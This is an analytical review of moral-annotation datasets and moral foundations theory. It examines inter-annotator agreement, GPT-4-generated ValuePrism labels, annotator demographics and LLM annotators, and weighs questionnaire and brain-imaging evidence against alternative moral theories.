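Researchers report PABAK because kappa is unstable when there are few positive cases. If the two annotators had marked 15 tweets in common and another 15 each, a difference of only a handful of tweets in a thousand, kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.48. But PABAK gives rare labels very high scores. Two people who each marked 3% of the tweets at random would score about 0.88, and two people who never marked anything would score 1.

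### The Twitter and Reddit corpora

Hoover and colleagues report both measures for every label and topic in the Twitter corpus, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the seven topics. Their paper also has a column for the whole corpus, but its figures match those for Hurricane Sandy in every row, which looks like a copying error.

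| Label | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.10 to 0.44 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Harm | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Fairness | 0.03 to 0.53 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| Cheating | 0.16 to 0.49 | 0.65 to 0.88 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 to 0.64 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Betrayal | 0.06 to 0.36 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Authority | −0.10 to 0.54 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| Subversion | 0.05 to 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.96 |
| Purity | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
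| Degradation | 0.07 to 0.28 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| Non-moral | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.16 to 0.62 |

Hoover and colleagues' conclusion from PABAK that agreement is reasonably high is too favourable for the rarest labels. In the hate speech tweets, purity has a PABAK of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.10, and only six of nearly 5,000 tweets ended up with the label. The annotators agreed mostly on tweets that were clearly not about purity.

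Trager and colleagues show agreement for the Reddit corpus only as a coloured grid without numbers. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) calculated PABAK for both corpora as a whole, with one label per foundation.

| Foundation | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Authority | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.58 | 0.83 |
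| Any foundation | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Reddit's higher figures for loyalty, authority and purity may only reflect how rarely those labels appear there, in 2% to 7% of comments. The Twitter figure for purity also looks wrong. *Learning Moral Diversity* counts purity or degradation in 9.3% of individual annotations. Even if two annotators never chose it for the same tweet, they would disagree on fewer than 19% of tweets, so PABAK would be about 0.63 or higher.

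The Twitter score in the last row is more informative because about half the tweets express a moral foundation, so rarity does little to inflate the score. A PABAK of 0.34 means that two trained annotators agreed only about 67% of the time on whether a tweet expressed any moral foundation.

### Datasets that drop disputed items

Agreement in theory-partitioned datasets can look much better. *JETHICS* reports a kappa for each part of its Japanese version of ETHICS.

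| Part | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Deontology: duties that follow from a role | 0.78 |
| Justice: reasons for special treatment | 0.78 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.74 |
| Deontology: excuses for refusing a request | 0.61 |
| Justice: what people deserve | 0.61 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.59 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.18 |

The utilitarianism figure is probably low because each worker judged which of two situations brings more well-being by their own idea of well-being.

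The agreement figures of 0.74 for commonsense morality and 0.3 for a moral foundation don't show that verdicts are more reliable than plural labels, because the tasks differ. A crowdworker wrote each Japanese example with a label in mind, and three or four others checked whether that label was appropriate. Twitter users didn't write their posts to illustrate a moral foundation, and the annotators had 11 labels to consider for each post.

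Researchers also differ in how they treat disputed items. Suppose two annotators sort 1,000 acts into right and wrong, use each answer half the time, and agree on 800. Their kappa is 0.6, but if the researchers delete the 200 disputed acts, kappa on the published dataset is 1, although the annotators are no better at judging than before. The Japanese dataset leaves out items with split votes, and much of ETHICS contains only examples on which at least four of five people agreed. Hoover and colleagues kept their disputed tweets. A fair comparison would need agreement figures for all the items in each dataset, including those later removed.

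Dropping split votes protects the quality of the utilitarianism part despite its low kappa, as *JETHICS* argues, but only partly, because annotators sometimes agree by chance. If three people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, all three would agree on a quarter of them, and the filter would keep those. The published utilitarianism part has 19,529 examples, almost as many as commonsense morality.

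### Approving GPT-4's labels

The main figure for ValuePrism is an approval rate. Sorensen and colleagues showed crowdworkers GPT-4's labels and explanations for about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the dataset. The three raters unanimously approved 91% of the values, rights and duties, and 87% of the valences.

Kappa for the same ratings was only 0.04 for the labels and 0.12 for the valences. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to skewed data, and kappa does drop when nearly every answer is "good". But raters rejected about 3% of labels, the same rate as in the purity example, and if three raters each rejected 3% at random, all three would approve $0.97^3$, or 91%, of the labels, which matches the published result. So although the raters agreed that GPT-4's labels are mostly acceptable, they hardly agreed on which ones are bad.

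An approval rate this high could also mean that the raters accepted almost anything. Another study by Sorensen and colleagues partly addresses this worry. Its raters judged the output of six systems, some much weaker than others. They accepted 72% of the valences from the smallest Kaleido model and 93% of GPT-4's, so they did notice bad valences, and kappa rose to 0.35 once there were more mistakes. The table includes rater agreement for that study (the first three rows) and for the comparison between Kaleido's lists and GPT-4's.

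| What raters judged | Agreement between pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a label is relevant | 90% | 0.07 |
| Whether an explanation is good | 84% | 0.18 |
| Whether a valence is correct | 86% | 0.35 |
| Which of two lists is more complete | 67% | 0.39 |
| Which of two lists is better overall | 57% | 0.17 |
| Which of two lists is more accurate | 46% | 0.05 |

Raters barely agreed on which list was more accurate, so Kaleido's wins on accuracy deserve less weight than its wins on completeness.

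Kaleido's relevance scores correlate only weakly with people's judgements (0.25 to 0.31), so they account for at most a tenth of the variation in people's answers. This probably understates Kaleido's performance. All 700 labels in the test came from ValuePrism, where GPT-4 had already chosen them as relevant, and people accepted nearly all of them, which left little variation to predict. A test that included clearly irrelevant labels would probably give a higher correlation.

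Approving a list is much easier than producing one. A rater who sees "honesty" beside a white lie to a friend only has to recognise the connection, while someone starting from nothing has to think of honesty, trust, the friend's well-being and whatever else matters. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they used GPT-4. When they invited raters to add missing values, rights or duties, they received suggestions only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because thinking of missing items takes effort and a paid crowdworker loses nothing by leaving the box empty.

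Other results suggest that GPT-4's lists are incomplete. When crowdworkers compared GPT-4's list with a longer one from Kaleido, they called the longer list more complete 86% of the time. In a separate study that asked people for their own opinions, participants reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret, because many of them wrote only "yes" or gave an answer such as "do what is correct" that isn't a value, right or duty. The rate also rose from under 1% to 30% when the question and participants changed, so neither number is a good measure of how much GPT-4 left out.

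### Who labelled the posts?

The labels in the Twitter corpus record what a small group of undergraduates at the University of Southern California thought the writers valued. Hoover and colleagues give the politics of 13 of these annotators, of whom ten were liberal to some degree, one was moderate and two were conservative to some degree. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they gave the most importance to care (3.67) and fairness (3.55), and much less to authority (1.96), loyalty (1.86) and purity (1.46).

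There may have been more than 13 annotators. *Learning Moral Diversity* counts 23 in the data, as do Skorski and Landowska. Perhaps only 13 filled in the questionnaires, or some people's work appears under more than one identifier, but none of the three papers explains the difference. If there were 23 people, the politics of ten of them are unknown.

The annotators' politics could matter most for the foundations they cared about least. A student who gives purity little weight may overlook it in a tweet about marriage, or notice it only when the writer uses religious words. Like-minded annotators can also overlook the same things, so liberal students could reach a high kappa on one set of labels while conservative students reached an equally high kappa on another.

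For the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then chose five to complete the annotation, partly because these five agreed well with the others. The annotators again lean liberal, and their families are wealthier than the average American family. Trager and colleagues repeat the earlier team's warning that pushing annotators to agree can hide natural differences in moral judgement. Selecting people for agreement carries the same risk and probably makes the published agreement higher than a new group of students would reach.

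### What a study of 613 Americans can show

GPT-4 wrote ValuePrism's labels, so there are no annotators whose backgrounds could reveal a bias. Sorensen and colleagues instead asked 613 people from different groups in the United States whether they agreed with the labels, and tried to reach marginalised groups in particular. The participants gave 31,000 answers about 683 labels for 100 situations, and agreed with the labels 81% of the time on average.

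Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity or education after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, two of the 32 tests passed the usual threshold, with men more likely than others to report a missing perspective and straight participants less likely to. One or two of 32 tests should pass by chance even if there are no real differences.

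This null result does not rule out a difference between liberals and conservatives. Liberals agreed with 82.6% of the labels and conservatives with 80.0%, but only 45 participants called themselves conservative (another 93 leaned that way). By the published standard errors, liberals' true agreement could be up to 17 points higher than conservatives' or up to 11 points lower. Those errors are probably too large, because they are about the size expected if each person had given one yes-or-no answer, and each gave about 50. Even with smaller errors, the study could have missed a modest difference.

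Average agreement can also hide differences that cancel out. These are some of the labels on which liberals and conservatives differed most.

| Situation | GPT-4's label | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributing rich people's land to the poor | Efficiency | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | Duty to protect life | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
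| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | Right to life | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free | Personal responsibility | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |

Some large gaps would appear by chance among 683 labels with so few people judging each one, so these rows don't prove that the groups differ. But many real gaps in opposite directions could cancel out and leave the same overall averages. Testing for such gaps would require comparing which labels each group accepted, rather than how many.

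Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) show in *That is Unacceptable* that averages can match while the details differ. They asked 57 students, activists and researchers to rate YouTube comments about six celebrities in trouble, on a scale from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). They then used a moral foundations questionnaire to sort the annotators into two groups, one of which gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

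Both groups had the same average score, 2.03, but the group that gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity was harsher on comments about the presenter Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and milder on comments about the singer Lizzo (2.59 against 2.72). These gaps are small. Lo and colleagues found no significant link between people's moral scores and their gender, age or occupation group, so a study that compared only demographic groups could have missed them.

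The ValuePrism study also took place only in the United States, and its participants mainly responded to labels that GPT-4 had produced. If GPT-4 systematically leaves out a value that matters to one community, members of that community could still agree with every label they see. The study is therefore better evidence that most Americans find most of the labels reasonable than that the labels cover every community's values. Participants did reject some labels, and only 8% agreed that a duty of gratitude might apply to tipping a landlord.

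### Disagreement as error

One explanation of disagreement is that each text has a correct label, which some annotators miss. Skorski and Landowska build this assumption into a Bayesian model that estimates the correct labels and the reliability of each annotator together. The probability that text $i$ has the true label $k$ is

$$\Pr(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}},$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common the label is and $\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives the answer $y_{ij}$ when the true label is $k$. Suppose 10% of texts express loyalty, and each annotator finds half of the true cases and wrongly marks 5% of the rest. If one annotator out of three marks a text, the probability that it expresses loyalty is 0.24. If two do, it is 0.85. A majority vote would round these to 0 and 1.

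Skorski and Landowska then added three language models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, as annotators. They compared balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true cases an annotator marks and the share of other cases it leaves unmarked. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in percent.

| Foundation | Twitter, average person | Twitter, Claude | Reddit, average person | Reddit, Claude |
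|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 71 | 78 | 76 | 90 |
| Fairness | 75 | 82 | 75 | 80 |
| Loyalty | 72 | 81 | 71 | 86 |
| Authority | 67 | 80 | 69 | 83 |
| Purity | 67 | 90 | 70 | 91 |
| Any foundation | 72 | 75 | 75 | 74 |

Skorski and Landowska conclude that the language models typically rank among the top quarter of annotators. The models beat the average person on nearly every foundation, but on Reddit all three did worse than average at deciding whether a comment expressed any foundation. The Reddit rankings also mean little, because by their count only six people labelled that corpus.

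The models did better mainly because they missed fewer cases. Across these two corpora and a third one of news articles, people missed 53% of the true cases and wrongly marked 10% of the others, while the models missed 19% and wrongly marked 16%. Balanced accuracy weights these two error rates equally, so missing fewer cases can raise the score even for rare labels, where a small rise in the false alarm rate can add more wrong labels than there are true cases. On Reddit, Claude found 91% of the comments about loyalty but also marked 19.5% of the others. If loyalty is as rare as the majority votes suggest (3.7% of comments), only about 15% of Claude's loyalty labels would be right, compared with about 25% of the average person's.

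Skorski and Landowska also argue that people overlook moral content, and an independent expert sided with the models in most of the posts the expert checked. For example, they report that no human annotator detected moral language in a Reddit comment that condemns a therapist for telling a friend something, calling it "immoral and extremely disrespectful". Claude marked all five foundations, including purity, on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. But the Reddit annotators could choose thin morality, which suits a general word like "immoral", while the models' instructions listed only the five foundations. In some of these apparent oversights, people may have seen moral condemnation but no particular foundation behind it.

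The Bayesian model also can't distinguish a mistake from a minority view. If one conservative annotator saw purity where her liberal colleagues didn't, the model would tend to count those labels as false alarms and rate her as less reliable.

### Disagreement as moral difference

Careless slips should be hard to predict. If a model gets better at predicting labels once it knows who gave them, at least part of the disagreement is systematic. *Learning Moral Diversity* tests this on the Twitter corpus by adding a layer to BERT that represents each of the 23 annotators. In the simpler version, BERT scores a tweet as virtue, vice or absent for one foundation, and the layer shifts the three scores by a fixed amount for each annotator:

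$$l'_{ij} = l_i + B_j,$$

where $l_i$ is BERT's scores for tweet $i$ and $B_j$ is the shift for annotator $j$. The fuller version learns a separate way of scoring tweets for each annotator, so two annotators can differ on some kinds of tweet and agree on others. The table gives F1 for predicting individual annotators' labels.

| Foundation | BERT alone | With a fixed shift per annotator | With separate scoring per annotator |
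|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.751 |
| Fairness | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Loyalty | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.700 |
| Authority | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Purity | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.728 |

The rise from 0.626 to 0.728 is good evidence that the annotators had consistent habits, but weaker evidence that those habits were moral. Replacing the learned shifts with a count of how often each annotator used each label worked about as well, so part of the gain may reflect only how readily people apply a label. Many annotators also worked on different sets of tweets, so an annotator's identity may give the model information about the topic.

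Some of the habits are harder to explain as general caution or eagerness. Two annotators with similar leanings on care had opposite leanings on fairness. The average gains were also larger for authority, loyalty and purity. *Learning Moral Diversity* connects this to earlier findings that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse the other three. The researchers couldn't test this explanation against the annotators' own moral scores because they didn't have access to them.

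Modelling individual annotators doesn't tell us which label a tweet should have. When the researchers averaged the fuller model's predictions for all 23 annotators, the result matched the combined label clearly less well than plain BERT did, partly because the model had to guess how people would label topics they had never worked on. Trager and colleagues found only modest gains from modelling individual annotators on Reddit data. They had selected their annotators for agreement, so there were probably fewer differences to model.

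*Will Annotators Disagree?* instead predicts which texts will divide people. It uses the Touché arguments, including one that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked this argument to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. Models trained directly to predict such splits had F1 scores of up to 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Models that first predicted each annotator's labels and then looked for differences scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the direct models were trained on equal numbers of disputed and undisputed cases. But the direct models' success suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the text itself, such as an argument that fits several values.

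People who share the same morals can disagree about a vague text even when they read it carefully. Lo and colleagues come closer to separating these causes of disagreement, because their annotators answered two questions about the same comments. Agreement beyond chance was 0.50 on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity, but 0.22 on how acceptable it was. Carelessness or unclear writing should lower agreement on both questions. The different answer scales may account for some of the gap, but the most likely explanation is that people can understand a comment in the same way and still judge it differently.

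## Do the moral foundations match the way people's moral judgements are organised?

Even perfect agreement between annotators wouldn't show that their foundation labels match real divisions in moral thinking. Evidence that they do has to come from psychology, mainly from questionnaires, brain scans and experiments on how people judge particular acts.

### The original questionnaire

Psychologists usually measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored questions, six for each of the five original foundations. Half ask how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to deciding right and wrong. The other half ask how much people agree with a moral statement, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue".

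*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews findings from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Several later studies replicated this pattern. The scores also help predict people's positions on disputed political issues, even after accounting for their ideology, age, gender and religious attendance.

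These group differences don't show that there are five separate foundations. If loyalty, authority and purity were three names for the same concern, conservatives would still score higher on all three. To test for separate concerns, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together from person to person:

$$x_q = \sum_k \lambda_{qk} f_k + e_q.$$

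Here $x_q$ is a person's answer to question $q$, $f_k$ is how strongly that person holds concern $k$, and $e_q$ covers everything else that affects the answer. The loading $\lambda_{qk}$ is how closely the question reflects the concern. If the theory is right, each question should have a high loading on its own foundation and loadings near zero on the others.

The questionnaire's creators found that five factors fit the answers better than one or two. Atari and colleagues cite later studies that agree, including *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, which tested the model on 3,994 New Zealanders. But Atari and colleagues add that the fit in all these studies was well below the usual standards.

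Zangari and colleagues, whose survey introduces the theory to language model researchers, view it more favourably, writing that the five factors emerged consistently across diverse cultures in a study by the theory's creators. But Atari and colleagues, who include several of those creators, point out that the study's cultural comparisons relied on people who found an academic website and answered in English. These respondents are unlikely to be typical of people in South Asia or East Asia.

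### Where the five factors broke down

Atari and colleagues and their critics both cite a test of a shorter, 20-question version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on students in 27 countries. The five-factor model failed in each of the first nine countries tried. In every one, it implied a correlation above 1 between two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that a model has more factors than the data can support.

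*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports the opposite result for the short version in 30 societies, where the data supported at least five kinds of moral concern. But the factor loadings differed between WEIRD and other societies, so the same question may not measure quite the same thing everywhere.

Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, looked for whatever factors British answers would support. They gave 428 people the full questionnaire and nine extra questions about liberty, which some psychologists count as a sixth foundation. A statistical check suggested five factors, but two of these had only two or three questions each, so Harper and Rhodes kept the other three:

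- Traditionalism combines questions about authority and purity with a few about loyalty.
- Compassion combines care and fairness.
- Liberty contains only the extra questions.

They then tested several models on another 322 people. The table gives each model's comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits the data than one that assumes no answers are related. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

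| Model | CFI |
|---|---|
| Five foundations | 0.73 |
| Five foundations and liberty | 0.66 |
| Two broad groups: care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and purity | 0.72 |
| Traditionalism, compassion and liberty | 0.77 |
| The same three after removing questions that fit badly | 0.87 |

Harper and Rhodes compare their final figure of 0.87 with the older models, but they reached it by removing questions that fit badly in data from the same 322 people. The fairer comparison, 0.77 with 0.73, shows only a small advantage, and both models fit poorly. The study is stronger evidence against the five-factor model than for the three-factor model that replaced it.

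The questionnaire may explain some of the poor fit. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed 464,229 people's answers and found that the model fit much better once it allowed for the two question formats. People who give a high rating to one "how relevant" question tend to do the same on the next, whatever it is about, which can make the foundations harder to detect.

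Zakharin and Bates (2021) found in *Remapping the foundations of morality* that none of the earlier models fit the answers of 2,271 people. Their own model has seven domains, a general factor for endorsing moral concerns of every kind, and a "tilt" factor that corresponds to the political left and right. The model also fit four further samples from Western and Eastern countries, with 9,225 people in total. This result supports pluralism about moral concerns but not the original list of five foundations.

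### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues responded by writing a new questionnaire. They removed the "how relevant" format, split fairness into equality and proportionality, and started with 116 questions. They cut these to 50 using samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, and kept 36 questions, six per foundation.

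With these 36 questions, the six-factor model had a CFI of 0.98 in the combined data. In a stricter test of whether the same structure holds in every country, the CFI was 0.896, just under the usual minimum. Both figures may be slightly too high because Atari and colleagues chose the final questions using the same people's answers. The fit is still much better than the original questionnaire's.

The loadings show what each factor mainly measures.

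| Foundation | Question with the highest loading | Question with the lowest loading |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Caring for people in emotional pain (0.74) | Comforting people who are going through something hard (0.64) |
| Equality | Everyone making the same amount of money (0.88) | Sharing rewards equally when some worked harder (0.38) |
| Proportionality | More money for people who work harder (0.72) | Recognising people on their merits (0.27) |
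| Loyalty | Being upset by disloyalty to one's country (0.83) | Loyalty within a sports team (0.10) |
| Authority | Teaching children to respect authority (0.59) | Having a strong leader (0.32) |
| Purity | Chastity as a virtue (0.84) | Treating the body like a temple (0.21) |

The loyalty factor is mostly about patriotism and the purity factor about sexual restraint, but annotators use these labels much more broadly. In the Reddit corpus, praise for a loyal friend is labelled loyalty, although the questionnaire provides little evidence that loyalty to friends belongs with loyalty to countries.

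The split of fairness into equality and proportionality has better support. Scores for the two had an average correlation of only 0.21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Equality was also the strongest predictor of left-wing views, while proportionality was associated with right-wing views.

Comparing countries remains difficult. Atari and colleagues checked whether people with the same underlying concern would give the same answers in different countries, and treated a foundation as comparable if at most 25% of its question baselines varied. Five foundations passed, loyalty only narrowly at 24.6%, but purity failed at 39.5%. Purity also had the strongest link with cultural distance from the United States, but because it failed the check, some of that apparent difference may come from how people understood the questions.

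The groupings also varied by country. In the United States, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another. In 16 of the 19 countries, all six formed a single cluster. Researchers who combine foundation labels into a "care and fairness" group and a "loyalty, authority and purity" group may therefore be applying an American pattern to people who don't share it. The evidence from these 19 countries is also limited, because participants had to be educated enough to complete an online survey, as PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports.

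### Differences between people and divisions within a mind

Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another, not how one person's moral thinking works. Suppose a religious community teaches both obedience and chastity. Its members will score high on both and outsiders lower on both, so the two concerns may form one factor. Every member could still tell disobedience from unchastity and react to them differently. The absence of a separate factor for a foundation is therefore weaker evidence against using it as a label than it first appears.

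The same distinction matters for the claim that the foundations are innate. One study found that individuals' scores varied substantially over time, and found little evidence that they were heritable. On his website, The Righteous Mind, Haidt replies that measurement problems in the first wave of the study's twin data undermine the result. Even if the result holds, the foundations could still be innate, because heritability concerns the genetic causes of differences between people, and a concern that everyone is born with could have a heritability of zero.

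Brain imaging comes closer to measuring what happens within one person. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people while they judged short descriptions of acts that violated either a moral foundation or an ordinary social convention. Moral violations of all kinds produced more activity than conventional ones in areas linked to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and intend.

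Because average activity in these shared areas could hide finer differences, Hopp and colleagues also looked at patterns across many points in the brain. According to UC Santa Barbara, where several of the researchers worked, a machine-learning program could reliably identify which foundation a person was judging. Hopp concludes there that monism and pluralism "are not necessarily mutually exclusive", since moral judgements share brain regions but also differ by foundation.

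This is good evidence that people process the descriptions differently, but the differences may not be moral. A story about a beating involves pain, and a story about incest involves sex and disgust. A program could tell these apart from brain activity even if people used the same process to decide that both acts were wrong. Ruling this out would require stories that differ only in the foundation they violate, which are hard to write because an act's content usually determines which foundation it violates.

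A later paper by Hopp, Youk and colleagues, *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, reports a single pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong an act seems. Together, the two results are consistent with people recognising several kinds of violation but rating them all on one scale of wrongness.

### Is every moral judgement about harm?

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend a simpler theory in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a 2015 post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They argue that people compare an act that breaks a norm with a mental template of harm, in which someone intentionally hurts a vulnerable victim. People condemn the act more strongly the more closely it matches this template. When no victim is obvious, they tend to perceive one. For example, someone who condemns blasphemy might feel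 that it damages souls or society.

On this view, liberals and conservatives share one moral foundation and disagree about what is harmful. In seven experiments, Schein and Gray found few significant differences between the two groups. For example, both groups gave broadly similar ratings to acts that were harmful, unfair, disobedient, disloyal or impure.

Gray and Keeney also challenged the main evidence that purity is special. They argued that researchers had compared typical, serious harms with impure acts that were much stranger and less severe. People might judge a violent assault differently from eating a pet dog that has died because one is harmful and the other impure, or because the assault is much worse and eating the dog is much weirder. Unless experiments control for severity and strangeness, a difference in judgements doesn't show that people have a separate mental system for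 purity.

Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto, who helped develop moral foundations theory, replied on the same society's (SPSP's) blog. They distinguish a strong claim, that all morality reduces to harm, from a weak one, that harm is the most common or important concern. In their view, Schein and Gray advertise the strong claim but test only the weak one. Haidt and colleagues already accept the weak claim, and concede that their own writing sometimes wrongly suggested all the foundations matter equally in everyday life.

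Haidt and colleagues also object to how Schein and Gray describe moral foundations theory. Gray's group treats each foundation as a self-contained mental module, so a single act that triggered both harm and purity would count against the theory. Haidt and colleagues say the theory requires only that the mind be prepared to moralise several kinds of concern, which can overlap. On that view, two foundation labels on one text are not evidence against the theory.

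Their statistical criticism is particularly strong. The experiments had between 79 and 111 participants each and grouped moderates with conservatives. If 100 people are split evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups must be at least about 0.56 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller political differences could easily go unnoticed, and including moderates would shrink the measured differences. A lack of significant results in such studies is weak evidence that the groups are the same.

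There is also positive evidence that purity works differently. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge violence and mistreatment more harshly when there is more of it, but that the amount makes much less difference to judgements of sacrilege or deviant sex. Weirdness and low severity don't obviously explain this, because the finding is about how judgements change with the amount, not how harsh they are on average. *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2014) makes a similar case against Gray using suicide, which is both serious and familiar.

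Haidt and colleagues add that the harm theory may only replace one question with another, since it must then explain why liberals and conservatives see harm in different places. Supporters of the theory have since answered that people make different assumptions about who or what is vulnerable, such as the environment or religious believers. This explains the difference if researchers can measure those assumptions independently of the moral judgements they are meant to explain. But if "harm" also covers offences against God, tradition and the nation, the theory comes close to renaming the other foundations.

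The evidence therefore favours the weak claim that harm is central to moral judgement. Many supposed differences between harm and purity may come from badly matched examples, but nobody has shown that the other moral concerns disappear once perceived harm is taken into account.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

Other critics accept that morality has several parts but divide it differently. In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) start from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They use game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another, to identify these problems, each of which should produce its own moral domain.

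| Problem of cooperation | Moral domain | Closest foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Family | Care, in part |
| Working together for mutual benefit | Group loyalty | Loyalty |
| Exchanging favours over time | Reciprocity | Proportionality, in part |
| Settling conflicts by showing strength or generosity | Heroism | None |
| Settling conflicts by giving way | Deference | Authority |
| Settling conflicts by dividing what is in dispute | Fairness | Equality |
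| Settling conflicts by respecting who had something first | Property | None |

Curry and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for these domains and compared it with the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Their results over four studies supported the seven factors but not the five foundations. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because they could write new questions to suit their theory, while the foundations questionnaire already had known faults and had not yet been revised.

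The cooperation theory's advantage for dataset designers is that its rule for deciding what belongs on the list leaves less room for dispute, because a problem in game theory either has a distinct solution or doesn't. Atari and colleagues repeat five criteria for moral foundations theory: a foundation should be common in judgements of other people, provoke automatic feelings, appear widely across cultures, show signs of being innate and have a plausible evolutionary origin. Researchers can still disagree at length over whether property or liberty meets these criteria.

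Defenders of the foundations can reply that their theory never depended on a fixed number. Its founders insist on pluralism and have already revised the list, so they could add property or family if the evidence were good enough. A missing foundation therefore wouldn't refute the theory, but this flexibility doesn't help annotators, who have to choose from a particular list.

The cooperation theory also has gaps, since it has no natural place for purity or for kindness to a stranger who will never return the favour. A defender could explain both as indirect ways of becoming a trusted partner, but an annotator would still have no obvious label for a post about a desecrated grave.

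### How a dataset would change

The three theories would lead to different labels for the same acts. The examples below are invented, and "supports" and "opposes" mean the same as in ValuePrism.

| Act | Moral foundations | Graded harm | Kinds of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing bread for one's hungry children | Care supports; fairness opposes | Slight harm to the shopkeeper; prevents serious harm to the children | Family supports; property opposes |
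| Burning one's own flag in private | Loyalty opposes | None to serious, depending on the annotator | Group loyalty opposes |
| Eating a pet dog that has died | Purity opposes | Little or none | No clear label |

A harm scheme would ask annotators to rate harm, perhaps from 0 to 4, instead of choosing between categories. If it recorded only one total for each act, it would lose the conflict that plural labels are meant to preserve. Designers could avoid this by asking annotators to name each victim and rate the harm to them. That would work for the stolen bread, where the shopkeeper and the children are different people. It would work less well for the white lie, because the same friend is spared hurt feelings and denied an honest opinion. Annotators would have to rate each harm separately, and they would soon be describing kinds of harm that look rather like values.

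Harm ratings would also shift disagreement into the scores rather than remove it. Two annotators might agree that burning a flag concerns loyalty but disagree about whether it matters. Under a harm scheme, one would rate it 0 and the other 4, and readers couldn't tell from the ratings that both were thinking about loyalty to the nation.

Using seven cooperation labels would keep the format of the existing corpora but change what they can distinguish. Theft would get its own label instead of sharing one with unequal pay or broken promises, which would help with the hundreds of ValuePrism situations about stealing bread. Researchers have already applied the theory to text in a 2024 study by Alfano, Cheong and Curry, listed in University of Oxford's *About the Lab*, which used machine reading to look for these morals in 256 societies.

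### Useful labels without a true theory

Labels can predict judgements even when the theory behind them is false. Suppose Schein and Gray are right that people condemn impure acts only because they imagine harm to the soul. A purity label would still help predict which acts religious people condemn, because it would mark the acts that tend to make them imagine that harm.

For the same reason, successful prediction is weak evidence for the foundations. Atari and colleagues tested both versions of their questionnaire on 1,410 people, mostly Americans, using 30 measures such as empathy, religiosity and political orientation. On average, the revised version accounted for 37% of the variation between people on these measures, and the original for 30%. The new questions are clearly more useful, but the original had most of the revised version's predictive power even though its factors fit poorly.

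Successful prediction also doesn't show which label is responsible for it. To check the proportionality questions, Atari and colleagues compared them with a scale that measures how much people want rewards to follow merit. Proportionality correlated with the scale at 0.50, as they had expected, but loyalty also correlated with it at 0.50, and purity at 0.47.

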